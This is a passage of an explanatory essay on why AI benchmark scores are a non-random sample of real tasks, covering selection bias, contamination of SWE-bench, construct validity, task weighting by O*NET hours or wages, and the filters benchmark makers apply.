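# Benchmarks as a non-random sample of the space of tasks

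## Benchmark scores as samples: the basic ideas

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to measure and compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and regulators have begun to rely on them too. Under the European Union's AI Act, benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models carry systemic risk (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*).

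People usually read a benchmark score to learn how well an AI system would do a wider body of work, such as programming, so they treat the benchmark as a sample of that work. The sample is not random, because benchmark makers favour tasks that they can state in text, run quickly and grade cheaply. Whether a score holds for other tasks therefore depends on how much these properties affect the system's chance of success.

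### From one item to a score

SWE-bench (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests whether language models can fix problems in real software. Its items come from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Each item gives the model an issue (a bug report or feature request) and the program's code from before anyone dealt with the issue. The model has to produce a patch, which is a set of edits to that code.

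One item concerns Django, a toolkit for building websites in the programming language Python. The issue is that Django's username check wrongly accepts a name that ends in a line break. Programmers fixed the bug by changing the end of a search pattern in two places. To grade a model's patch, a program applies it and runs two sets of unit tests, which are short programs that check whether code behaves as it should. The first set fails until the bug is fixed. The second set passes both before and after the fix, so it catches patches that break something else. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the model is not shown the tests and passes the item only if its patch passes all of them.

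The item score $s_i$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the benchmark score is the average over all $n$ items:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

A model that passes 300 of 500 items scores 60%. Every item counts equally, whatever its size. In SWE-bench, for example, the human-written fixes average about 33 edited lines, and the largest has 5,888.

In 2023 the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tested, Claude 2, resolved 4.8% of the problems in SWE-bench, even when given a list of the files to edit. OpenAI later had software engineers check part of the benchmark and released the 500 problems that passed as SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026 the best score on that version was 80.9%.

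### Random samples and selection bias

Opinion polls are a more familiar example of the same problem. Suppose a town council wants to know what share of adults take the bus every week. The target population, the full set about which the council wants to draw a conclusion, is all the adults in the town. The council's pollsters draw their sample from a list of telephone numbers, which is called the sampling frame. If each number has the same chance of a call, the pollsters have a random sample of the people on the list, but people without a phone have no chance of a call.

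Suppose 80% of adults have phones, and 50% of them take the bus weekly, compared with 60% of adults without phones. The true share of weekly bus riders is then 52%, but the phone poll will tend towards 50%. Any single result may miss the true figure for two reasons. The first reason is sampling error, which depends on who happened to be called. With 1,000 calls, the usual 95% margin is about 3 percentage points either way, so a result of 50% is compatible with the true figure. With 100,000 calls, the margin shrinks to about 0.3 points. The second reason is selection bias, the 2 points the poll loses by leaving out people without phones, and making more calls doesn't reduce it. The larger poll is slightly more accurate on average, but the margin around a result of 50% now excludes the true 52%.

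Bias arises when the property that keeps people out of the sample is related to how they would answer. If adults without phones took the bus as often as everyone else, leaving them out would not bias the poll.

A benchmark's target population is a set of tasks, weighted by how much each kind matters. It might be every issue in a company's software, or all the work in a catalogue such as O*NET, the US Department of Labor's list of occupations and their tasks. SWE-bench's sampling frame was about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 popular Python projects, of which 2,294 passed its filters.

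Standard statistics for benchmark scores deal only with sampling error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) assumes that a benchmark's questions were drawn at random from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. A score of 60% on 500 questions would then have a standard error of about 2.2 points, and four times as many questions would halve it. Adding questions helps less when they come in groups. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, similarly distinguishes benchmark accuracy, measured on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which covers the wider universe of similar questions. Both approaches help distinguish real differences between models from noise,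 but the wider universe in each case consists of questions like the ones already chosen. For SWE-bench, that means more GitHub issues that come with tests, so an error bar does not show how well the score generalizes to programming as a whole.

*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) demonstrates the effect of non-random sampling on AI data. The researchers had a full set of model responses that people had accepted or rejected. They drew samples in which rejected responses were about twice as likely to appear as the others, then analysed the samples as if they were random. The resulting bias was about as large as in a typical opt-in online survey panel. As the samples grew, the bias remained, and the 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. The paper quotes the statistician Xiao-Li Meng on this pattern: "The bigger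 the data, the surer we fool ourselves." The researchers could measure the bias because they had the full set of responses, but nobody has scores for the tasks that a real benchmark leaves out.

### Contamination and construct validity

Benchmark scores can mislead for other reasons, and two of them are easy to confuse with selection bias.

Contamination means that a model was trained on the test items or their solutions. SWE-bench is vulnerable because its problems come from public code that developers also use as training data. OpenAI used one of its models to test three others (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) for memorized content from SWE-bench Verified. All three reproduced parts of some problems or their fixes. Given only the identifier of the Django username item, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both the bug report and the exact fix. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark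 and advised other developers to do the same.

Contamination and selection bias are separate problems. If someone created 500 new problems using the SWE-bench procedure and kept them secret, contamination would disappear, but selection bias would remain because the problems would still be issues from popular Python projects with tests attached. Conversely, a random sample of tasks could still leak into training data.

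Construct validity, a term from psychology, is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. In *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues illustrate it with puzzle games that rank players against chief executives. Speed at sudoku is a poor measure of who is smarter, no matter how many puzzles each person solves.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), by the same group, is the largest study of the question for language models. For it, 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. A typical fault is that the score also depends on a second skill, which the benchmark does not measure separately. For example, about a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a set format such as JSON, a notation for structured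 data, so a model that reasons well but formats badly will appear to reason badly. That fault would remain even if the items were a random sample of all reasoning problems.

The review also treats a benchmark's items as a sample from a much larger set of possible items, and it reports how those items were chosen. It found that 17.1% of the benchmarks made some use of random sampling and 27.0% made some use of convenience sampling (taking whatever data is at hand). Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Exact matching against a stored answer contributed to the score in 81.3%, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement), so these percentages are approximate, but a shift of a few points would not change the broad pattern.

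A benchmark can also have both a selection problem and a validity problem. Some benchmarks reuse questions from the AIME, an American mathematics contest that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that success on such questions would not predict success on problems with larger numbers. The sample is unrepresentative, and "mathematical reasoning" is too broad a name for what the questions measure.

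Faulty grading is a validity problem too, and it can lower scores. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the issue, so correct solutions failed. OpenAI audited only problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved, and flaws are probably more common in that group than in the full benchmark. The 82 or so flawed problems are about 16% of the benchmark's 500, so at least that share of the benchmark is flawed. A later OpenAI audit found similar flaws in SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended as a replacement.

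### Level, rank and trend

A benchmark score can be used to support three kinds of claims about tasks outside the benchmark: how often a system succeeds (level), which of two systems is better (rank), and how fast systems improve (trend). Any one of these can be wrong while the other two hold. If every system does 25 points worse on untested tasks, the levels are wrong, but the order and the yearly gains are right. If two nearly equal systems are in the opposite order on untested tasks, the ranking is wrong, but the levels and trend barely change. If each system's scores on tested and untested tasks match today, but scores on the tested tasks rose much faster to reach that point, only the trend is wrong.

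The best direct evidence on score levels comes from METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR asked four maintainers, the programmers who decide what enters a project's code, to review patches from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. This is holistic grading, in which people judge whether they would accept the work in practice. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the original human fixes that projects had merged, so METR scaled the models' results to that baseline. The scaled acceptance rate was still about 24 points below the score from automatic tests. METR does not treat this gap as a fixed limit on what the models can do, because they had one attempt and could not respond to comments as a human programmer would. But the gap does mean that a 60% score cannot be read as "60% of these issues resolved to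 the maintainers' satisfaction".

In the same study, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed the tests almost equally often (61 and 60 patches), but GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models. This result hints that rankings may depend on what is measured. Evidence from other branches of machine learning, however, suggests that rankings are fairly stable. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, audited ten benchmarks for tasks such as recommending products, and found that seven left out between 20% and 99.97% of their source units. Li could restore the missing entries in one of these, a test of predicting links between word meanings, and doing so changed the order of only one of 15 pairs of models. That reversal disappeared under a second common metric, and also when Li adjusted for how well connected the added entries were.

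Research on trends often uses the time horizon. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which the system succeeds half the time. METR estimates it by timing human experts on each task and fitting a curve that relates those times to the system's success rate.

According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), time horizons for operating websites and desktop programs were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks, but were growing at similar rates. A forecast for computer use based on software results would therefore have been about right on the growth rate but far too high on the level. The software trend did not carry over to Tesla's self-driving system, whose horizon doubled about every 20 months, compared with every two to six months for software and reasoning. These estimates are rough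 because METR often had only overall scores. Within software, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found little sign of slower progress on somewhat more realistic tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, though they could not exclude it. In METR's maintainer study, the estimated yearly gain was 9.6 points lower under human review than under automatic tests, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level and shrank when METR kept only the leading models.

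### The argument in premises

The case against carrying scores over to new kinds of task has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Benchmark makers choose tasks that are easy to verify, that fit into text, that are short and that cost little to run.
2. These properties are related to how often AI systems succeed.
3. Therefore, benchmark scores need not carry over to tasks that lack these properties.

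Benchmark makers largely accept the first premise. Jimenez and colleagues wrote that models' answers must be easy to verify, and gave this as a reason to use coding tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR describes the tasks behind its time horizons as self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check. The tasks are also short enough that by May 2026 METR warned that the suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that deciding to automate grading can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can score.

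The argument depends more on the second premise. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, suggests why it might hold. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and an automatic score rewards its successes. A task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough for this kind of training, so models should improve fastest on the sort of task that benchmarks contain, which can make scores too high as a guide to other tasks. But the paper also describes ways that scores can be too low. An agent that could do a web task may fail because it is blocked by a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors. Low budgets can also hide ability. One engineer spent about $20,000 on having Claude write a working compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), and nobody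 can spend that on each of several hundred benchmark items.

The argument shows only that scores need not carry over. They may still carry over quite well, just as the bus poll would be accurate if people with and without phones travelled alike. METR wrote in 2025 that it expected benchmarks to be easier than real tasks in the same field, but did not know how large the gap was, or whether it was a constant factor or a difference in the rate of progress. The argument does not settle this either, because it does not establish how strongly the properties that get a task into a benchmark are related to an AI system's success at it.

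## What counts as the full population of tasks

The town council in the bus example knew which people it wanted to learn about. Anyone who asks what an AI system can do has to first decide which tasks they want to learn about, because a sample of tasks can be biased only relative to some larger set.

If $s_t$ is a system's success rate on tasks of kind $t$, and $w_t$ is the weight of that kind in the target population (with all the weights adding up to 1), the system's score on the whole population is

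$$S = \sum_t w_t s_t$$

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) defines a model's generality as its average performance over a distribution of tasks, but does not specify the distribution. The four main candidates are every task that a computer program can describe, human mental abilities, paid work, and whatever people would hand over to AI if it could do it.

### Every computable task

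The broadest candidate comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they include every environment that a program can describe. An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples the environment tosses two coins, and the agent earns a dollar each time it correctly predicts the number of heads. An agent's overall score is

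$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the "universal intelligence" of the agent $\pi$. $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1, and $\mu$ is one of those environments. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves with every extra bit, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10.

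Legg and Hutter could not weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They gave simple ones more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence is preferable. For example, most people who see 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), however, rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

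Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because $K$ is uncomputable. Confirming that a program is the shortest one that produces a given output requires knowing what every shorter program does. Some of those programs run forever, and no general method can identify all of them. Legg and Hutter offer the formula as a definition and accept that any practical test would approximate it.

The weights also depend on the reference machine, which is in effect the programming language used to measure program length. Changing the machine alters each $K(\mu)$ by at most a fixed number of bits, but each bit doubles or halves a weight. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that this could change the ranking of agents, though they expected little effect on highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) constructed a machine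 that gives most of the weight to one environment. This environment behaves normally while the agent follows a chosen policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. On that machine, the chosen policy scores close to the maximum, even if the policy is to do nothing. Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, but they knew of no satisfactory definition of a natural one, and they concluded that the score is "entirely subjective".

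Even if everyone agreed on a machine, the weights would not suit most questions about AI. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but those at or below 100 bits almost completely determine the score. A description of the Django bug from SWE-bench would have to include Django's code, which probably takes millions of bits. The bug would therefore have a weight of practically zero, and so would nearly all the work people do for a living.

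The no-free-lunch theorems show that we can't compare systems by counting every problem equally, so we can't avoid choosing weights this way even when the set of problems is finite. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a simple version. A problem attaches one of $k$ labels to each item in a finite set, and a method sees some of the labels and guesses the rest. Averaged over all possible problems, every method gets $(k-1)/k$ of its guesses wrong.

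Suppose, for example, that four items are each labeled 0 or 1, which makes 16 possible problems, and that we weight these problems equally. A method sees the labels of three items and guesses the fourth. Whatever the three labels are, exactly two of the 16 problems match them, and the fourth label is 0 in one and 1 in the other. Averaged over the 16 problems, every method is therefore right half the time, the same as a coin toss. Weighting the problems equally amounts to assuming that we can learn nothing about the future from the past. Under that assumption, in Lattimore and Hutter's example, a sky that people have classified as blue for 1,000 years is as likely as not to be green tomorrow.

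If the target population were all problems, weighted equally, every system would perform equally well on average, and no benchmark could distinguish good systems from bad ones. Some methods can beat guessing if simple problems get more weight, though Lattimore and Hutter describe their own proof of this as extremely weak. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) adds that the theorem's practical relevance depends on which problems occur in the real world, since failure on problems nobody wants to solve doesn't matter. The weights therefore have to come from people's interests rather than from mathematics.

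### Human mental abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists built from more than a century of mental test results. Each of the ten abilities counts for 10% of the total: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed.

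On this scale GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and zero for long-term memory storage. The total depends heavily on weighting the ten abilities equally. If general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics together made up half the score and the other seven abilities shared the rest, GPT-5 would get 68%. Hendrycks and colleagues say that other weightings could be reasonable and that the total could mislead, so they recommend reporting all ten results.

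The list is also narrower than human ability, and it deliberately leaves out physical skills. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the ten abilities with an earlier list of 16 from the same tradition, which includes touch, smell and movement. There may be other, less obvious gaps. Psychologists derived these categories by looking at which tests the same people tend to do well on. This method finds abilities on which people differ, so it could miss one that nearly every adult has and an AI system lacks.

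This population is useful for judging how closely a machine resembles a human mind. It is much less useful to an employer, because most jobs combine several abilities and the 10% weights do not reflect how often a job needs each one. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation.

### Paid work

Most attempts to define the population by what people do start from O\*NET. O\*NET divides the US workforce into 22 job families and 923 occupations, with 18,797 tasks in all, according to *A benchmark map of the US economy* by Mercor, a company that supplies data to AI developers. Lawyers have 22 tasks, among them "Interpret laws, rulings and regulations for individuals and businesses" and "Supervise legal assistants". O\*NET also publishes survey results in which workers rate how important each task is and report how often they do it.

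The list has no built-in weights for comparing tasks across the economy. The simplest choice is to count every task once, which gives a yearly duty of a rare occupation the same weight as something that millions of people do all day. Weighting by employment counts each task by the number of people whose occupation includes it, but still ignores how long they spend on it. Hours and wages take more data. For task $t$ in occupation $o$, the weight by wages is proportional to

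$$N_o \times h_o \times q_t \times r_o$$

where $N_o$ is the number of workers, $h_o$ is the hours each of them works, $q_t$ is the share of those hours that goes to the task, and $r_o$ is hourly pay. Leaving out $r_o$ gives the weight by hours. Hours suit questions about how people's working days might change. Wages suit questions about market value, and they make an hour of a surgeon's work count for several hours of a care worker's.

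$q_t$ has been missing because O\*NET does not record how long tasks take. Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) estimate it for 876 occupations in *Estimating time spent on work tasks*. They multiply the number of times a worker does a task each day by how long it takes each time. The frequencies come from O\*NET's surveys. For the durations, the researchers had GPT-5.2 compare pairs of tasks within each occupation and pick the longer one, then combined the answers into a ranking. They used an optimization program to search for durations that respected the ranking and filled a seven-hour day. In 64% of occupations, no solution fitted the whole ranking, so they dropped some of its constraints.

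Weighting tasks by working time can substantially change an occupation's estimated exposure to AI. An earlier method classed 44% of massage therapists' tasks as "exposed", meaning that a language model could save substantial time on them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate that these tasks, such as keeping treatment records, take up only 16% of a therapist's working time. For actuaries, the exposed share rises from 37% of tasks to 89% of time, because they spend most of the day on calculation and analysis. Of the 25 occupations most exposed under the earlier weights, 11 are no longer in the top 25 under time weights.

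These estimates are rough. The researchers asked 52 workers in five occupations to rank their own tasks by duration, and the rank correlation with the model-based rankings ranged from 0.50 to 0.66. Individual workers agreed with their group's combined ranking about as well, but this check tests only the order of the durations, not the shares of time. Tamkin and McCrory's earlier estimates, made by asking a language model for the shares directly, correlate with the new ones at 0.55. A large difference like the one for actuaries would probably remain with better data, but a difference of a few points might not.

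### How weights change which benchmark looks representative

Suppose a firm has three kinds of work: updating records, analysing data and meeting clients. An AI system succeeds at 90% of the record tasks, 50% of the analyses and 20% of the client meetings. Two benchmarks test only the first two kinds of work, in different proportions. The table gives each mix and the resulting success rate.

| | Records | Analysis | Meetings | System's success rate |
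|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark A | 75% | 25% | 0% | 80% |
| Benchmark B | 25% | 75% | 0% | 60% |
| Firm's work, by number of tasks | 70% | 20% | 10% | 75% |
| Firm's work, by hours | 20% | 60% | 20% | 52% |
| Firm's work, by wages | 10% | 40% | 50% | 39% |

If the firm counts tasks, benchmark A looks representative, with an error of 5 points compared with 15 for B. If it counts hours, A's error rises to 28 points and B's falls to 8. If it weights the work by wages, meetings led by highly paid partners make up half of the total, and both benchmarks are far too optimistic.

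The choice between weighting by number of tasks and weighting by hours can also reverse a ranking. A rival system that succeeds at 70% of the record tasks, 65% of the analyses and 20% of the meetings would lose by number of tasks (64% to 75%) and win by hours (57% to 52%). Both results are correct, but the first measures the share of tasks a system succeeds at, and the second measures the share of hours those tasks account for.

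### What O\*NET leaves out

O\*NET describes occupations, so it omits unpaid activities such as caring for one's own parents, studying or filling in tax returns. The American Time Use Survey covers the whole day and could supply rough weights for these, although Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found its categories too coarse for individual work tasks.

A list of separate tasks also leaves out much of what connects them. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) argue in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* that a piece of work is complete only when the next person can check it and use it. A correct figure without a source, for instance, is little help to a reviewer. Success on single tasks can therefore overstate success on a project. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete only about 35% of ten-step projects without an error if nobody corrects its mistakes. Some O\*NET tasks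 do involve coordination, such as supervising assistants, but an average over tasks does not measure whether the output of one task is usable in the next.

The list also changes over time. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) compiled a database of new US job titles over eight decades, and its 2021 draft, by Autor, Salomons and Seegmiller, estimated that most people now work in kinds of job that appeared after 1940. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) used the same data to assign about 20% of labour in 2018 to job titles added since 1990. This is probably too high, because it assumes that a new title has as many workers as an old one in the same occupation. The MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* reports a later estimate by Autor and co-authors that 18% of US workers in 2011–2023 held jobs introduced since 1970. On any of these estimates, a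 list of tasks made in one decade would miss a sizeable part of the work done a few decades later.

Official occupational lists are slow to include new kinds of work. According to *NLP Occupational Emergence Analysis* (2026), the US occupational system updates its skill descriptions on a five-year survey cycle, whereas the shared vocabulary of a new kind of work can form within a month. *Noise is Signal* (2026) reports that researchers searched O\*NET for "prompt engineer" in June 2026 and got 20 results, including civil engineers and entertainers, none of which described the role.

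### Tasks people would hand over

The fourth candidate would fill many of these gaps. It is all the tasks that people would give to an AI system if it could do them, weighted by how often they would ask or how much they would pay. It includes unpaid activity, new work, and things that hardly anyone does today because human time costs too much, such as checking every footnote in a long book against its source. This may be the most relevant population for a developer deciding what to build.

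Nobody has a list of everything people might want AI to do. Usage logs record only what people ask of current systems, so they rarely include tasks those systems can't do, such as folding laundry. Surveys could ask what people would delegate, but the answers would depend on assumptions about price, reliability and trust. The population also shifts as AI improves, because people who find that a system handles one job well will think of others. For now, paid work weighted by hours is the most practical choice for broad questions about the economy, though it doesn't cover everything people might want done.

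### The grain of the list

Whichever population one chooses, benchmark coverage depends on how finely one divides the tasks. Mercor's set of 29 benchmarks reaches 16 of the 22 job families but only 924 of the 18,797 tasks, so the same benchmarks can appear to cover most of the economy or very little of it. Hua and colleagues group O\*NET's tasks into 18 work activities, such as analysis and record-keeping, and a handful of benchmarks could touch all 18.

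How finely a list divides work into tasks also affects the weights. O\*NET lists 22 tasks for lawyers. One is paperwork, with six kinds of document as examples, from wills to contracts. By task count, paperwork makes up about 5% of the occupation. If O\*NET listed the six kinds of document separately, paperwork would make up 6 of 27 tasks, or 22%, even though lawyers' days would be the same. Weighting by hours avoids this problem because the six smaller tasks would take the same total hours as the original one.

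Coarse categories can group tasks of very different difficulty. For example, "Write fiction or nonfiction prose" is a single O\*NET task that could mean writing a short notice or the third chapter of a novel. But finer categories are not always better, since each needs its own test items and its own weight. A sensible rule is to keep dividing categories until the tasks within each are about equally hard for the systems under test. Sampling only some of the tasks in a category will then do little to distort the results.

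### Why a limited population is enough

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue that no benchmark can represent general ability. Their title comes from a children's book in which Grover, a Sesame Street character, visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world. Its rooms hold an arbitrary assortment of things, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

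Raji and colleagues' main examples are ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tests. The makers of GLUE asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and dropped some for reasons such as licensing problems and awkward formats. In ImageNet, 45% of the images came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India, although its makers described it as highly comprehensive. Raji and colleagues call such collections "samples of convenience". They think adding more tasks would not solve the problem, because every dataset is finite and reflects the choices of the people who made it.

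Psychologists faced a similar problem decades earlier. In the 1940s and 1950s, Egon Brunswik argued that experimenters should sample situations as carefully as they sampled people, an approach he called representative design. In a study of a single student that he published in 1944, an experimenter stopped her at irregular intervals during her ordinary days and asked her to judge the size of whatever she was looking at. The results showed how well she judged sizes in the situations she met, though they could not be generalized to human vision as a whole.

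Lee Cronbach and his colleagues turned a related idea into a statistical method, generalizability theory, which they set out in full in 1972. In this theory the user of a test must name a "universe of generalization", the set of tasks, graders and occasions over which the result should hold. The theory then estimates how well a sample from that universe stands in for the whole. In the simplest case, in which every system attempts the same $n$ tasks, the reliability of a comparison between systems is

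$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{st}^2 / n}$$

where $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance of the systems' true averages, and $\sigma_{st}^2$ is the variance that arises because different systems do well on different tasks (together with random error). If the second variance is four times the first, 20 tasks give a reliability of 0.83. The formula assumes that the tasks are a random sample from the named universe, so it offers no support for conclusions about tasks outside it.

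This reply concedes much of the objection. Raji and colleagues themselves recommend benchmarks for concrete, well-scoped tasks, and *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) accepts a benchmark when its task is itself the goal, as in reading X-ray images. Brunswik and Cronbach add that a limited population can still be wide. "Paid computer work in the United States in 2026, weighted by hours" covers an enormous range of tasks, but someone could list them, sample from the list and check whether the sample matches it. Nobody could do that for "language understanding", because there is no list of tasks to sample from.

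## How tasks are chosen for benchmarks

Benchmark makers rarely have a list of tasks to sample from. They collect candidate tasks and keep the ones that make workable tests. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), by Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at that research group, gives the usual recipe for a reasoning benchmark. The tasks are text-only and easy to grade, experts can do them in several hours, and experts do them better than current models. Other benchmark makers describe further conditions. Together these make eight selection filters, which are properties a task needs to enter a benchmark and stay in use:

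1. The maker can state the task in text.
2. It needs little outside context.
3. A person can do it in hours.
4. A program can grade it.
5. It is cheap to run.
6. Human experts do it better than current models.
7. Models fail at it now but may succeed within a year or two.
8. Models have not yet mastered it.

Few benchmarks apply all eight, and makers often edit a task until it passes instead of rejecting it.

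Some of these habits date from a time when AI could do much less. Researchers working on language models in 2016 rarely imagined them doing useful paid work, so they probably saw little reason to build more than cheap, simple stand-ins for such work. Models then improved faster than the designers expected, which still happens. Tom Adamczewski, who developed a coding benchmark called MirrorCode, said on an Epoch AI podcast in 2026 that models had mastered many of its early tasks before its release.

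To see what the filters do, suppose a supplier tells a building firm that an invoice is unpaid, and the firm's bookkeeper has to find out why. She compares a photographed delivery note with the accounts, remembers that the supplier changed its name last year, phones the supplier, and writes a short explanation for her boss.

### Turning a job into a test

Text is easy to store and works with every language model, so a benchmark maker would start by typing out a task's materials, such as a delivery note. Some tasks can't be converted to text this way. Epoch AI's staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave AI systems the manual, and asked which step first used each part. In May 2026 the top models scored around 40%, on a task that people seemed able to do in well under half an hour. Burnham's impression is that visual and spatial reasoning lags behind reasoning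 about text, though it is improving rapidly. A text-only benchmark therefore probably makes AI look better than one that included tasks with pictures.

The maker then has to put what the bookkeeper knows from experience into the instructions, such as the fact that the supplier changed its name, because everyone who takes the test needs the same information. In a January 2026 note on the limits of its time-horizon research, METR listed low context as one way its tasks differ from real work, because they are isolated and don't require prior knowledge of a codebase. An employee who has spent years with a company's code loses that advantage on such tasks, so AI looks better by comparison. This filter also removes tasks with gaps in the instructions. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, dropped 24 tasks in which the model was meant to refuse or ask for clarification. There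 were few of these tasks, and they would have needed a person to reply to the model.

Long tasks are expensive because benchmark developers have to pay experts to do them for comparison. METR found this very costly, and most of the longer tasks in its original suite have estimated human times instead of measured ones. This filter removes the phone call and the wait for an answer from the bookkeeper's task, and it also removes whole projects that take a team several months. METR pointed out that most human work of that length requires collaboration, while its suite had no tasks with repeated exchanges between the AI and a person. Success rates in METR's data fall as tasks get longer, so leaving out long tasks probably raises scores.

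But length may matter less when the instructions are exact. In MirrorCode, an AI system has to rebuild a program using its documentation and a working copy, without the source code. In early 2026, models could rebuild a text-formatting tool whose original version has about 16,000 lines of code. Adamczewski guessed that this would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI.

The grading filter probably excludes more tasks than any other. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) explains that developers want to run evaluations quickly and regularly, which limits them to clean tasks with definite answers. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) describes the rules for Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that AI agents carry out by typing commands to a computer. The program that grades each task must catch nearly all errors and accept nearly all correct solutions. As a rough check,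 if two experts each wrote a grading program from the task description alone, any solution that passed one should pass the other. Requests like "make this game more fun" fail this check. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) asked contributors for questions with a single answer, such as a number or a formula, and ruled out proofs, which are a large part of what mathematicians produce.

The bookkeeper's explanation to her boss therefore becomes a question about how much the firm owes. In early 2026, Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's article about his job, gave Claude Opus 4.5 survey data and asked for a publishable article. He sent about 40 comments over two rounds, but the result had so many small errors of style and fact that he would rather have started again. A similar cut would remove most of this task, because a program could have checked the figures but not whether the article was worth publishing.

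Automatic grading tends to make AI look better, as METR found when software maintainers accepted fewer patches than passed the tests. But AI sometimes does well on work that is hard to grade. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI-written proofs by the same criteria as the students' proofs, and Google's system reached the gold-medal standard. Burnham recommends more tests of this kind, such as entering AI-written stories in contests or submitting AI-written papers to journals, because those fields already have people who judge such work.

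Cost is the last practical limit. A benchmark that is cheap to run can include hundreds of tasks and test every new model, but keeping costs low leaves out work such as AI research. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) notes that realistic experiments need so many specialized processors that supplying them for a test is expensive at some scales and impractical at others. Terminal-Bench also rules out live outside services because they change over time, so the bookkeeper's task would use a saved copy of the accounts.

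Cost could bias scores in either direction. Live systems and real equipment give an AI system more chances to fail, so removing them probably raises scores. But a tight budget can also cut off attempts that would have succeeded with more computing time. Epoch AI lists the value of extra thinking time as an open question. In experiments so far, each doubling of thinking effort has improved performance by a roughly constant amount at best.

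By this stage, all that remains of the bookkeeper's job is a page of typed records and a request for one number. The task may still be a good test of careful reading, but it omits the parts of the job that depended on memory, other people, and judgment about what the boss needed to know.

### Choosing by difficulty

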